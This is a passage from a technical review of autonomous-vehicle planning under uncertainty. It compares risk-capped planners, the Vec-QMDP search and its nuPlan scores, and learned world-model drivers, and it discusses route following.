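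The sets still grow quickly as the planner looks further ahead, which makes the car very cautious. Liu and colleagues measured this on a simulated three-lane highway. A planner that had to avoid a large box around every possible position completed 61.0 percent of 10,000 runs. It never crashed, but it stopped in the other 39.0 percent. RADIUS, with a cap of 0.05, completed 80.3 percent, stopped in 18.9 percent and crashed in 0.8 percent.

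Da (2022) argues in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* that much of this caution is unnecessary. An autonomous car follows only the first tenth of a second or so of each planned path before it receives new information and replans. If a slow car ahead might stay in its lane or move over, its reachable set eventually covers both lanes, and no single path gets past. But the slow car can't block both lanes at once, so the autonomous car can prepare one path for each case.

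Da's planner therefore produces a tree of paths instead of a single path. Each path is planned for one possible future and has to avoid collisions only in that future. Two paths may separate only after the car has had time to see which future is happening (the tests used a sensing delay of 0.1 s). The tree resembles a POMDP policy because the car's actions depend on what it later observes, but the collision check uses no probabilities.

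In one test, the ego vehicle and another car approached a junction from different directions, at equal distances, and the other car either braked or continued. The reactive planner went first in 35.6 percent of runs, and a single-path planner did so in 11.6 percent. When an oncoming car might turn left across the ego vehicle's lane, the figures were 57.4 and 33.8 percent. Neither planner had a collision in these tests, so the single-path planner's extra caution brought no measurable benefit.

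The guarantee has limits, however. In a harder merging test, the reactive planner collided in 5 percent of runs and the single-path planner in 16 percent. Da attributes these collisions to scripted drivers who behaved unrealistically or even maliciously, for example by trapping the ego vehicle between a car that braked and another that didn't. If the sensors fail after the car has committed to a plan with several branches, the car also can't choose the right branch, so Da recommends a separate emergency procedure.

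### Manoeuvre choice under a cap in 2026

Researchers have recently tried to make caps practical when other drivers have several possible manoeuvres. In *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (March 2026), Li, Liu and Chen describe a planner that chooses the ego vehicle's manoeuvre and, in the same calculation, checks that the car can physically carry it out. They tested it on simulated lane changes, but the same decision arises at a junction, where another car may continue, slow down or turn.

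The program lists the possible manoeuvres of each nearby car, such as moving left while accelerating, and drops sequences whose probability is below a threshold. For every remaining sequence it predicts the car's average position and the uncertainty around it. The ego vehicle then has to keep this distance:

average gap ≥ minimum gap + z × standard deviation

The required gap is the minimum gap plus z standard deviations, where z depends on the risk cap and is about 1.64 for 5 percent and 2.33 for 1 percent. Checking the distance against this gap replaces a difficult probability calculation. In the urban test, the minimum gap was 6 m and the standard deviation about 0.95 m, so tightening the cap from 5 to 1 percent raises the required gap from 7.6 m to 8.2 m. With stricter caps, the ego vehicle moved out from behind a slower car earlier.

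In a separate highway test, the planner covered about 1,400 m in 45 s, compared with 1,250 m for a rule-based driver using IDM and MOBIL. The rule-based driver continued its lane change while a car approached quickly from behind, forcing that car to brake sharply. The planner accelerated to keep the gap open. This was only one scenario, though, and Li and colleagues supplied the probabilities of the other drivers' manoeuvres in advance and left learning better ones to future work.

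The cap is also weaker than it appears, because Li and colleagues state it for all cars and time steps together, but the distance check applies it separately to each car at each time step. With two cars and three steps, six checks at 5 percent each guarantee only that the combined risk is no more than 30 percent. RADIUS avoids this by adding the risks and comparing the total with the cap.

Dropping unlikely manoeuvres can also leave risks out of the plan. In the urban test, the threshold was so high that the program kept only each car's most likely manoeuvre, which was to stay in its lane at a steady speed. A sudden turn across the ego vehicle's path with a probability of 10 percent would have no effect on the plan, even with a cap of 1 percent. Li and colleagues used this high threshold to simplify the analysis and much lower ones in their other tests, but keeping more manoeuvres makes the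 calculation take longer.

They also prove that if the planner finds an acceptable plan at the start, it will keep finding one. The proof assumes that a cautious backup policy can always satisfy the safety constraints. On a highway, that policy might be to stay in the lane and slow down. A car that has crept halfway into a blocked junction may have no such option, since stopping there can be as dangerous as going on.

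## Searching thousands of futures in 14 milliseconds

At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 m in half a second. A planner that takes that long over each decision acts on outdated information about the street, so developers usually allow about a tenth of a second per planning cycle. In 2019, Ilievski and colleagues judged that planning over everyone's intentions was intractable in busy scenes. *Vec-QMDP*, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the carmaker Li Auto published in February 2026, challenges that judgement. Their planner, also called Vec-QMDP, searches thousands of possible futures in 14 ms, during which the car moves about 20 cm.

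### One planning cycle

Suppose the ego vehicle is following a van, and a car in the lane to its right may cut in. Each cycle begins with QCNet, a neural network that predicts several trajectories for every nearby road user and gives each trajectory a probability. Those probabilities serve as the planner's belief.

The program then draws 64 scenarios from the belief. Each scenario fixes one trajectory for every road user, so if QCNet gives the cut-in a probability of one in eight, the cut-in happens in about 8 of the 64.

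In each scenario, the program searches for the ego vehicle's best sequence of manoeuvres. The nine manoeuvres combine three paths (such as staying in the lane or moving to the next one) with three lateral positions (centred or 1 m to either side). Each manoeuvre lasts 2 s and the search covers 8 s, so there are 9⁴ = 6,561 possible sequences. The simulated ego vehicle controls its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and changes lanes only if a MOBIL check permits it. The reward covers safety, efficiency and comfort, with safety dominant. Like POMCP, the search spends most of its time on branches that have done well so far.

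Finally, the program averages the value of each possible first manoeuvre over all the scenarios. In an invented example, staying behind the van is worth 10 in the 56 scenarios without a cut-in and −60 in the other 8, for an average of 1.25. Moving one lane to the left is worth 7 in every scenario, so the planner moves left, whereas a planner that evaluated only the most likely future would stay behind the van.

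The chosen sequence is only a rough plan. To refine it, the program simulates the ego vehicle following the sequence in each of 64 scenarios, which gives 64 slightly different trajectories, and checks how well each would do in the other scenarios. Checking all of them against each other would take 4,096 tests, so the program makes eight groups of eight and compares only within each group, which takes 512. The car follows the trajectory with the best weighted average until the next cycle.

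Ordinary draws can miss rare dangers, so for the refinement the program draws a new set of scenarios in which dangerous behaviour is more common. It gives the dangerous scenarios less weight to compensate. For example, if an event has a probability of 1 percent but the program draws it 20 percent of the time, each scenario containing the event gets a twentieth of its normal weight. The earlier search over manoeuvres uses ordinary draws, so it can still overlook a rare cut-in.

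### Why separate trees suit a processor

In a full belief-tree search, the car must take the same action in every scenario where it would have seen the same things so far, because it can't tell those scenarios apart. The program must combine the results from those scenarios before it can choose the action, so processors working on different scenarios often have to wait for each other.

QMDP removes this requirement by assuming that the car will know which scenario it is in after the first manoeuvre. Each scenario gets its own tree, and the program combines results only when it averages the values of the first manoeuvres. The gain in speed comes from working on all the scenarios at once. The trees are no smaller, and with 64 scenarios either kind of search has at most about 420,000 end points.

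In the tests, the program ran eight threads, each of which could apply one instruction to eight numbers at once, so it could process 64 scenarios in parallel. This is efficient only if the eight scenarios in a thread need the same calculation. When one needs a lane-change check, the other seven wait. Simulations that start early in the 8 s also run for longer, so the program guides the eight searches towards branches of similar depth. This made the search up to 24 percent faster and hardly affected the driving scores.

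### Earlier attempts to speed up the search

Vec-QMDP is a faster version of the planner Hi-Drive, which *BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presented under an earlier name. Hi-Drive uses DESPOT but searches over whole manoeuvres instead of small changes in speed, so it can look 9 s ahead with few decisions. It keeps a belief about whether each driver intends to keep or change lanes, and about how aggressively they drive.

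Hi-Drive had no collisions in tests on 100 recorded traffic scenes from Shanghai, each lasting 40 s. A version that planned only for the most likely future collided in 2 percent of runs.

*HyP-DESPOT* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2018) sped up the calculation with a graphics processor (GPU), which can run thousands of simple calculations at once. An ordinary processor searched the tree, and the GPU simulated what would follow from each new branch. This built the tree 344 times as fast as DESPOT for a robot crossing a partly unknown map, but only 15 times as fast for a vehicle in a crowd. The crowd task had more than 10¹¹² possible observations, so scenarios that began together soon split into separate branches, leaving less work for the GPU to do in parallel. On a real vehicle with a top speed of 1 m/s, the planner made about three decisions per second.

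*Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* introduced VOPP, which runs entirely on a GPU. Most searches repeatedly pick the action with the best running score, so parallel simulations have to coordinate their updates to those scores. VOPP draws its actions at random, favouring those with good scores, and then updates all the scores at a given depth together. In a puzzle where two robots have to find out which rocks are worth collecting, VOPP scored 50.0 with 0.05 s per decision, while HyP-DESPOT scored 47.9 with 1 s. VOPP also keeps the observation branches that QMDP drops, so it can account for the benefit of gathering information before acting.

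*Vec-QMDP* argues that GPUs are poorly suited to driving because, when one scenario calls for yielding and another for overtaking, a GPU has to process them one after the other. But the paper acknowledges that widely differing scenarios slow its own planner too. It did not run VOPP for comparison, and VOPP's own tests did not include road traffic, so nobody has yet shown which approach is faster for a car.

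### The nuPlan results

Vec-QMDP's driving tests used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Each test starts from a recorded moment, and the planner then drives for 15 s. In the non-reactive version, everyone else repeats what they did in the recording. In the reactive version, the other vehicles follow the IDM, but pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements.

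The score includes a weighted average of four measures: keeping enough time before a possible collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), obeying the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A car that covers 80 percent of the expected distance and drives uncomfortably, but is otherwise perfect, gets (5 + 4 + 4 + 0) ÷ 16 = 0.81, or 81 out of 100. Serious faults multiply this average by a factor as low as 0. Hitting another vehicle, for example, usually reduces the score to 0.

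There are three common test sets. Val14 has 1,118 ordinary scenes and Test14-random has 268. Test14-hard has 272 scenes in which a rule-based planner called PDM did worst, according to *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025). The table gives scores with non-reactive traffic. Its results for Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, include an extra step that refines the planner's output.

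| Planner | Val14 | Test14-random | Test14-hard | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec-QMDP | 94.36 | 95.21 | 82.84 | 14 ms |
| Vec-QMDP, less time | 94.16 | 95.21 | 82.30 | 9 ms |
| HyP-DESPOT | 93.26 | 93.69 | 81.82 | 259 ms |
| Hi-Drive | 93.22 | 93.46 | 81.22 | 503 ms |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | 94.26 | 94.80 | 78.87 | over 80 ms |
| Replay of the human driver | 93.53 | 94.03 | 85.96 | – |

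Vec-QMDP improves speed far more than it improves driving. At its average rate, it simulates about 23,600 branches in 14 ms, while HyP-DESPOT simulates about 2,800 in 259 ms, but their scores on the hard set differ by only about one point. The comparison also puts HyP-DESPOT at a disadvantage, because the version in the table is Hi-Drive running on several processor threads, without the GPU that Cai and colleagues used.

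Vec-QMDP also scored higher on the collision-related measures, though only slightly on the hard set. For avoiding at-fault collisions, it scored 99.36 on Val14 and HyP-DESPOT scored 98.74, which is equivalent to about seven fewer collisions for Vec-QMDP. On the hard set the scores were 96.76 and 96.32, a difference of about one collision. Switching off the step that keeps the searches at similar depths raised Vec-QMDP's score there to 96.98, so a difference this small may be chance. For keeping enough time before a possible collision, Vec-QMDP scored 93.91 on Val14 and HyP-DESPOT 90.79, while on the hard set they scored 83.79 and 83.46.

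The 14 ms covers only planning. QCNet's predictions take more than three times as long, bringing the total to 65 ms. Detecting the other road users would add more time. The tests ran on a server processor. Based on measurements of a different program, the developers expect a computer suitable for a car to be about 2.2 times slower, so planning would take about 31 ms. If prediction slowed down by the same factor, the total would be about 143 ms, longer than the usual cycle but well below Hi-Drive's time for planning alone.

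Vec-QMDP's scores stopped rising at about 14 ms, even when it ran for 100 ms. Beyond that point, something other than search speed must be limiting its driving. The likely causes are the quality of the predictions, the short list of manoeuvres and the QMDP assumption.

### What the comparison says about QMDP

The developers take Vec-QMDP's better safety scores as a sign that QMDP planning is no less safe than full POMDP planning. The comparison can't establish this, because Vec-QMDP also searched about eight times as many branches as HyP-DESPOT. Vec-QMDP would have the same one-point lead if the QMDP assumption lowered its score by two points and the larger search raised it by three. The developers could separate these effects by limiting Vec-QMDP to the number of branches HyP-DESPOT searched, or by letting HyP-DESPOT run until its score stopped rising.

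They acknowledge that QMDP cannot fully account for actions taken mainly to gather information, and they offer two replies. First, most driving software already predicts a fixed set of trajectories before planning begins, so QMDP's assumption fits how these systems work. Second, the car plans again with new predictions in every cycle, so it continues to learn from whatever it happens to see. This argument is good for a car with a clear view of traffic, but it does not help a car waiting beside a wall that hides the road, because the car learns nothing by standing still.

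They also reply that designers can add a reward for reducing uncertainty. In a one-robot version of the rock puzzle, Vec-QMDP with this bonus scored 16.8 in 4.2 ms per decision, while DESPOT scored 13.4 in 661 ms. The bonus could also work at the wall, where it would only have to outweigh the extra 1 s of delay that QMDP expects from creeping forward. But unlike checking a rock, edging into a junction may be dangerous, and the developers did not test the bonus in traffic.

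### What the simulated traffic leaves out

NuPlan gives the planner the position of every recorded road user, so it rarely tests whether a car should move to get a better view. Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic errors to the positions and sizes of other road users, and one learned planner's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. The experiment covered inaccurate measurements, but not a cyclist whom the sensors miss entirely.

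Vec-QMDP's search also assumes that other road users never react to the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the planner evaluates a move into a gap 15 m ahead of a car doing 14 m/s. In the search, that car keeps its speed and reaches the ego vehicle in under 4 s, so the planner rejects the move, although a real driver would probably slow down. The planner can also accept a move it should reject. If QCNet predicts that the other driver will slow down anyway, the simulated gap stays open however abruptly the ego vehicle moves in.

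This assumption is correct in the non-reactive tests, where the other road users follow fixed paths. On the hard set with reactive traffic, Vec-QMDP still scored highest, at 84.23, compared with 83.07 for Hi-Drive and 82.83 for HyP-DESPOT. But both of those planners used the same QCNet trajectories as Vec-QMDP for this comparison, whereas the original Hi-Drive simulated drivers who respond to one another. The results therefore do not show how much a planner loses by ignoring reactions.

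The reactive traffic is limited. *nuPlan-R* (2025) criticises IDM drivers for behaving too uniformly and replaces them with learned ones. IDM drivers also respond only to vehicles in their own lane. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) examined the 51 Val14 scenes in which a version of PDM scored below 60. They attributed 20 to faults in the simulation, such as the ego vehicle starting off the road, and another 8 to dangerous driving by the simulated cars, such as running a red light. Planners therefore lose some points on nuPlan for reasons that have little to do with their planning.

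A planner can also score well without these methods. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports that a textbook planner, which chooses from a fixed set of paths along the route, scored 79.3 on the hard set with reactive traffic. That is only about five points below Vec-QMDP.

### Following a route for 15 seconds

The nuPlan simulator gives a planner the known route that the human driver followed, so the planner doesn't choose its own. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) explains that the test has to supply a destination because turning left and turning right at a junction could otherwise be equally good answers. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes how the PDM planner searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and follows their centre line.

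Since speeds in nuPlan reach about 15 m/s, a 15 s scene covers at most about 225 m. This is enough to show whether a car keeps moving and stays on the road, and sometimes whether it makes the next turn. The score measures progress along the human driver's route, so it can't show whether another road would have been quicker. The scene is also too short to show the consequences of being in the wrong lane for an exit 500 m away.

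Dauner and colleagues add that the score depends mainly on short-term actions. The simulator controls the car using only the first 2 s of each plan, which for Vec-QMDP is the first of four manoeuvres. The later three affect the score only by influencing which manoeuvre the planner chooses first.

Lane changes have surprisingly little effect on Val14 scores. PDM scores 92 even though it cannot change lanes. According to *Sequence of Expert* (2025), only 70 of the 1,118 scenes in Val14 carry a lane-change label. Hallgarten and colleagues checked the labelled scenes in which PDM scored below 90 and found that the human driver had changed lanes when the route did not require it.

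To test this missing skill, they built interPlan, a benchmark of 80 altered nuPlan scenes, 30 of which require the car to change lanes to reach its goal. They varied the traffic density and the behaviour of the other drivers. Some brake as soon as the car starts to enter their lane, while others react only once it is fully in. The score includes the share of required lane changes that the car completes, a measure that *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) notes is missing from nuPlan.

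PDM never reached the goal lane in these 30 scenes, though it never caused a collision. A planner using the IDM and MOBIL reached the goal lane in 52 percent of them but avoided collisions in only 80 percent. Some of its collisions happened because it wrongly predicted that a car approaching from behind would brake. A belief about whether each driver will make room should help with this problem. The interPlan score penalizes missed goals only lightly, so PDM still received 62 out of 100 in the lane-change scenes for driving safely and comfortably.

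Researchers still use interPlan. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports results on it as well as on nuPlan, but the published tests of Vec-QMDP do not include it. Vec-QMDP's fixed trajectories could be a handicap on interPlan, because in dense traffic the ego vehicle may have to enter a lane before the driver behind makes room.

The Shanghai scenes show route following better because they last 40 s. When Jin and colleagues shortened Hi-Drive's planning horizon from 9 s to 4 s, it still had no collisions, but it missed its goal in 1.1 percent of runs instead of none. Hi-Drive's reward includes a penalty that rises steeply as the car gets further from its goal lane, so the planner scores better if it starts moving over early. The only terms listed for Vec-QMDP's reward are safety, efficiency and comfort. At 15 m/s, Vec-QMDP's 8 s search covers 120 m. If an exit is 400 m ahead and the exit lane is filling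 up, the search ends long before the point where the car would miss the exit.

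## Learned drivers that keep no explicit belief

Vec-QMDP uses a neural network to predict traffic, but it still gives each prediction a probability and searches through the possibilities. Many papers from 2025 and 2026 define the same kind of POMDP, then train a network that maps sensor data or vehicle positions to an action without assigning probabilities to predictions or searching through them. The network usually learns by reinforcement learning, in which it drives in a simulator and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely.

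These drivers replace the belief in three main ways. Some act on the latest observation alone, and some keep a memory of earlier observations. Others learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and use its internal state in place of the hidden state.

### Acting on the latest observation

*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a POMDP in which other drivers' styles and intentions are hidden, and describes its solution as a rule that maps observations to actions. In general, though, the best rule has to use the belief or the whole history.

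On the freeway ramp, merging is worthwhile only after the other car has slowed twice. A network that receives only "slowing" or "not slowing" can't distinguish the first slowing from the second, so its best option is to give way immediately, for a value of 0 instead of 0.9. If the network also receives the ego vehicle's position on the ramp, it can achieve 0.9, because a car following the best plan reaches the second look only if the other car slowed during the first. The latest observation is therefore sometimes enough, but not when a cyclist has just disappeared behind a bus, because nothing in the current image shows that the cyclist is there.

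*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) openly uses the observation "in place of the latent state". Its driver receives a bird's-eye image of the surroundings, its own speed and control settings, and the next stretch of its route. A single image shows a cyclist's position but not their speed.

The main idea of *DriveVLM-RL* is to use a vision-language model during training to help compute the reward. When a detector finds a pedestrian or cyclist, the model examines three successive camera frames and describes the danger in words. Another program turns the description into part of the reward. The car doesn't need the language model after training, so it can react quickly. But the reward depends on movement across three frames, while the driver has to choose its actions using only one.

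Huang and colleagues tested the driver in the CARLA simulator on ten new routes in the town where it had trained. It reached its destination in 57 percent of runs, against 40 percent for their earlier method, VLM-RL, and 50 percent for a driver with a hand-tuned reward. They trained each method three times, so these rates correspond to 17, 12 and 15 successes in 30 runs, and the lead over the hand-tuned reward is only two runs. The new driver collided more often than VLM-RL (0.20 times per run against 0.10), but its average collision speed was 1.8 km/h instead of 10.1 km/h. In four unfamiliar towns, its success rate fell to 5.8 percent, although its collisions were still the slowest.

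### Carrying a memory

*Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (Tram, Batkovic and colleagues, 2019) uses a network with a memory called an LSTM (long short-term memory). The memory stores a list of numbers and combines them with each new observation to produce a new list. A belief update has the same form, but here training determines what the numbers represent, and none of them is the probability that a driver will yield.

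The simulated drivers took priority, gave way, or slowed without stopping. The network chose whether to go first, give way, or follow one of up to four cars, and a separate controller set the acceleration. With two crossings in succession, the car got through both in 95.2 percent of runs, compared with 90.9 percent for an older controller. The experiment compared controllers, not networks with and without a memory, so it doesn't show how much the memory helped.

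### A separate state for each vehicle

A world model adds prediction to the memory. DreamerV3, a widely used general-purpose method, learns one internal state for the whole scene by reconstructing what it observes. In *Dream to Drive with Predictive Individual World Model*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this mixes vehicles together and captures their intentions poorly. Their model, PIWM, keeps a separate state for each vehicle and learns by predicting where vehicles will go.

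PIWM receives the positions and headings of the ego vehicle and the ten nearest vehicles over the last 2 s. Each vehicle's state has a memory part and a random part. At every step, the network first predicts the random part from the memory, then corrects it using the new positions. This resembles the prediction and correction in Bayes' rule, but the result is a list of numbers without assigned meanings. An attention step then lets each vehicle's state reflect what the others are doing.

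The network has to use these states to predict the next 2 s of movement for the ego vehicle and its five nearest neighbours. When two cars approach a junction at the same speed but only one is going to turn, the network predicts better if it stores clues that distinguish them, such as a slight drift towards one side. The state can therefore encode intentions that nobody has labelled.

The driving policy then trains inside the world model. Starting from a real situation, the program simulates 15 steps (1.5 s) of driving, and a second network estimates the reward that would follow. The policy chooses only the target speed, which can be 0, 3, 6 or 9 m/s. Standing still subtracts 3 from the reward every second, while driving at full speed subtracts nothing. A collision subtracts 30 at very low speed and 60 at full speed, so without discounting, the worst collision counts the same as 20 s of standing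 still.

Gao and colleagues tested the drivers using recordings of a US road with three unsignalled intersections. The ego vehicle replaced one recorded car, and the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A run succeeded if the ego vehicle completed at least 90 percent of its path in time without a collision. One experiment trained and tested the drivers on the same eight difficult scenes, and another used 476 scenes for training and 156 new ones for testing.

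| Driver | Success, 8 hard scenes | Collisions, 8 hard scenes | Success, 156 new scenes | Collisions, 156 new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIWM | 85.0% | 14.2% | 74.8% | 23.9% |
| Separate states, but no trajectory prediction | 50.0% | – | 61.1% | – |
| DreamerV3 | 40.0% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 32.1% |
| DQN, a learned driver without a world model | 29.2% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 34.4% |
| Random speeds | 0.0% | 100.0% | 41.7% | 46.8% |

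Giving each vehicle its own state helped a little, but most of the improvement came with trajectory prediction and attention. Predictions of 1 to 1.5 s were too short to reveal intentions, and predictions of 3.5 to 4 s were too inaccurate to be useful.

The new scenes were easier than they sound, since random speeds succeeded in 42 percent of them. But the replayed traffic doesn't react, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, so it can cause collisions that real drivers would avoid. If the ego vehicle goes more slowly than the human it replaced, the recorded car behind may drive into it. All the baselines were learned or random drivers, so the results don't show whether PIWM would beat a planner with an explicit belief.

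### Learning from a camera and a laser scanner

PIWM relies on other software to detect vehicles. *Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) feeds a small camera image and 120 laser distance readings directly into a world model. The model's state consists of 256 memory numbers and 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The network calculates probabilities for those values, but the values don't correspond to anything an engineer could name, such as "about to change lanes".

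DreamerV3 trains its policy only on imagined driving. Dreamer-SAC also uses steps taken in the simulator, because imagined driving becomes less accurate the longer it continues. Over five imagined steps, the average error in the predicted reward rose from 0.86 to 3.70. Training with five imagined steps still produced the best driving, with an average total reward of 371, compared with 286 for twenty steps. With no imagined steps, the policy learned to keep the car still.

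Li and colleagues tested the drivers on a curved highway about three times as long as the training road. Dreamer-SAC had 1.56 collisions per kilometre, and DreamerV3 had 2.88 while driving over 50 percent faster. SAC, the same learning method without a world model, had 1.68 collisions per kilometre, only slightly more than Dreamer-SAC. But it left the road 8.85 times per kilometre, compared with 1.37 for Dreamer-SAC. Dreamer-SAC's advantage over SAC was therefore mostly in staying on the road, which has little to do with other drivers' intentions.

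### The case for learning and the case for beliefs

The main argument for learning is that nobody has to write down how other drivers behave, and a network can pick up patterns that no formula includes. However, a network trained in a simulator still depends on the simulator's drivers. Tram and colleagues wrote those drivers by hand, so the driver model moved from the planner to the training environment. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a learned planner can perform badly when it meets drivers unlike those in its training.

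Learned drivers and POMDP planners can both make use of recorded traffic. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained a driver model on recordings from 11 locations by rewarding behaviour that a second network could not distinguish from human driving. When they simulated whole scenes with it for 10 s, 0.65 percent of the vehicles collided, compared with 10.6 percent for a model that simply copied recorded actions. A POMDP planner could use such a model for its predictions. The planner would still need a belief, because the model requires each vehicle's route, and in live traffic the planner would have to estimate the probability of each possible route.

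Another argument for learning is that a network can use camera images directly. An ordinary belief update needs the probability of each possible image in each state, which nobody can specify. But these drivers provide little evidence for this argument, because PIWM receives vehicle positions and DriveVLM-RL receives an image drawn from the simulator's perfect labels. Only Dreamer-SAC uses raw sensor data, and its task is driving on a single curved highway.

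Schäfers and Krale object that drivers trained from images to actions are hard to explain, come without guarantees and perform unpredictably. If a planner keeps an explicit belief, an engineer can look up that it gave another driver an 80 percent chance of yielding, then check whether about 80 percent of the drivers given that chance did yield. PIWM's predicted trajectories can be drawn on a map, which is useful after a failure, but the policy acts on the state from which they are predicted, and that state may contain other information.

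An explicit belief also keeps the estimate of what will happen separate from the decision about how much risk to take. A designer could lower the cap on collision risk in Huang and colleagues' 2019 left-turn planner without changing its model of other drivers. In PIWM, the collision penalty shapes the policy during training, so making the car more cautious requires retraining. Training the policy with the desired level of caution as an input could avoid this, but none of these learned drivers has such an input.

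### Putting an image classifier inside the belief

Schäfers and Krale's method combines learned vision with explicit planning. They train a network to classify images, so that a picture of a traffic light produces probabilities for green, yellow and red. Bayes' rule normally needs the reverse, the probability of the picture given the colour. The two are proportional if every colour counts as equally likely before the network sees the picture. The classifier's output can then go directly into the belief update:

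new belief ∝ classifier's probability × probability of other sensor readings × predicted belief

In their model, a green light stays green with probability 0.6 and turns red with probability 0.4. Suppose the car was certain that the light was green, and the classifier now gives green 0.7, red 0.2 and yellow 0.1. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives 0.42 for green, 0.08 for red and 0 for yellow, which normalize to a belief of 84 percent green and 16 percent red. Crossing on red subtracts 100 from the reward and waiting subtracts 1, so the car should wait. A designer who changed the penalty would have to recompute the policy, which took about seven minutes in the tests, but could keep the same classifier.

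The first test of the method used a simulated intersection with real photographs of traffic lights and a siren that the car detected imperfectly. A second test used a grid of 25 cells, where the only clue to the current cell was a photograph of the flower growing there. The table gives average total rewards, and higher is better.

| Method | Intersection | Flower grid |
|---|---|---|
| Told what each image shows | −3.32 | 57.8 |
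| Classifier inside the belief update | −3.57 | 56.6 |
| Same planner, using only the latest classification | −3.41 | 45.1 |
| DQN, trained from images to actions | −6.35 | 34.5 |
| Ignores the images | −15.4 | 24.3 |

Keeping a belief made no difference at the intersection, where one photograph is usually enough to identify the colour of the light. It helped considerably on the flower grid, because the classifier made more mistakes there and the car's earlier position could help correct them. Driving among people whose intentions become clear gradually is probably closer to the flower grid, although neither test included other drivers.

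The method still depends on the classifier's probabilities matching how likely its classifications are to be right. Schäfers and Krale added versions that give less weight to uncertain classifications, but at the intersection the classifier was often confident and wrong about noisy images, which these versions couldn't detect. Scale is another obstacle. The intersection has only 42 states, and when they used POMCP, a search method better suited to large problems, the score fell to −15.7, about the same as ignoring the images. They attribute the drop to an inefficient implementation, since the beliefs remained accurate.

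### Telling a learned driver where to go

Drivers that keep no explicit belief still separate routes from manoeuvres. PIWM follows the recorded car's exact path and controls only speed, and Tram and colleagues' driver also has a fixed route. Konstantinidis and colleagues mark each piece of road as on or off the assigned route. DriveVLM-RL receives the next 15 points on a shortest route, spaced 2 m apart, which cover about 30 m ahead. Dreamer-SAC's inputs include no route, and it needs none on its highway.

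Other learned drivers receive a short command such as "turn left". *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that real-world datasets infer these commands from where the human driver went, so the command in the training data always matches a turn the driver made. Wu (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, found that planners consequently ignored the command more than 30 percent of the time when given a different one from the original at an intersection.

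A command can also be too vague. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes a car that received the command "go straight" at a Y-shaped junction and drove into the space between the two branches.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, released in 2026, accepts more precise instructions. The 10-billion-parameter model turns camera images and text into a planned path. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* presents navigation guidance as a new feature and gives "turn left in 200m" as an example. The model card, *alpamayo 1 5 10b*, lists the standard input as only 0.4 s of images from four cameras, plus the car's last 16 positions, recorded ten times a second. This is close to acting on the latest observation alone, because a cyclist who went behind a bus a second ago would not appear in any of the images.

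### When the car cannot follow the instruction

Neither PIWM nor DriveVLM-RL can choose another road. PIWM can't steer either, so if a parked truck blocks its path, its only useful option is to stop. DriveVLM-RL can steer around a small obstacle, but a training run ends if the car strays more than 3 m from the lane centre or stays almost stationary for 90 s.

A driver that receives a turn command has more freedom, since it can delay the turn. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) shows a car that receives a right-turn command too early, while the road still bends left. The planner SparseDrive steers into the lane divider, while another planner, which scores many drivable paths before choosing one, follows the bend. This single scene illustrates the benefit of treating the command as one consideration among several.

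However, better-timed or more detailed route instructions don't correct most failed turns. In *LaWanle* (2026), giving one planner its command 40 m before the junction corrected only 2 of 20 failed turns. Giving another planner target points along a human driver's path corrected 6 of 12, but a trivial change to the run corrected 4 of 12.

Researchers pay less attention to what the car does after missing a turn. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) tests whether a driver follows a series of instructions, and after one failure it counts all the remaining instructions about turns and lanes on that route as failed. The car is then on a different road from the one the instructions describe, so the test can't measure recovery. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists a path, a written explanation and answers to questions among Alpamayo's outputs, but not a new route. A separate navigation program would have to notice the missed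 turn and send new instructions. An instruction like "Turn left in 200m" also doesn't include the length of the detour if the car misses the turn, so the driver has no basis for deciding whether to take a tight gap to make it.

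## Choosing lanes and roads together

The freeway experiment by Sunberg and Kochenderfer ends if the ego vehicle passes the 1,000 m limit without reaching the left lane. On a real freeway, the trip would continue and the passenger would arrive two or twenty minutes late, depending on the distance to the next exit. The reward doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the planner accepts the same risk to avoid either detour.

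Suppose a designer treats forcing another driver to brake hard as equivalent to 200 minutes of delay. If a gap is the car's only chance of making its exit, the gap is worth taking at up to a 1 percent risk of forcing hard braking when missing the exit would add two minutes, and up to a 10 percent risk when it would add twenty. In the experiment's terms, the weight λ would have to be 100 for the two-minute detour and 10 for the twenty-minute one. Some designers would object that a passenger's delay should never justify extra risk to other people. They could set a fixed cap on the risk, but the length of the detour would still affect how early the car should start moving over and whether it should overtake a truck on the way.

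### When separate planners lose nothing

A route planner and a manoeuvre planner can work separately without loss under two conditions. The car must be able to drive the route in real traffic, and the manoeuvre planner must have the cost-to-go for every lane in which its plan might end. The cost-to-go is the expected remaining cost of reaching the destination from a given place and lane. The planner then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest expected total:

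total = cost during the manoeuvre + cost-to-go at the point where it ends

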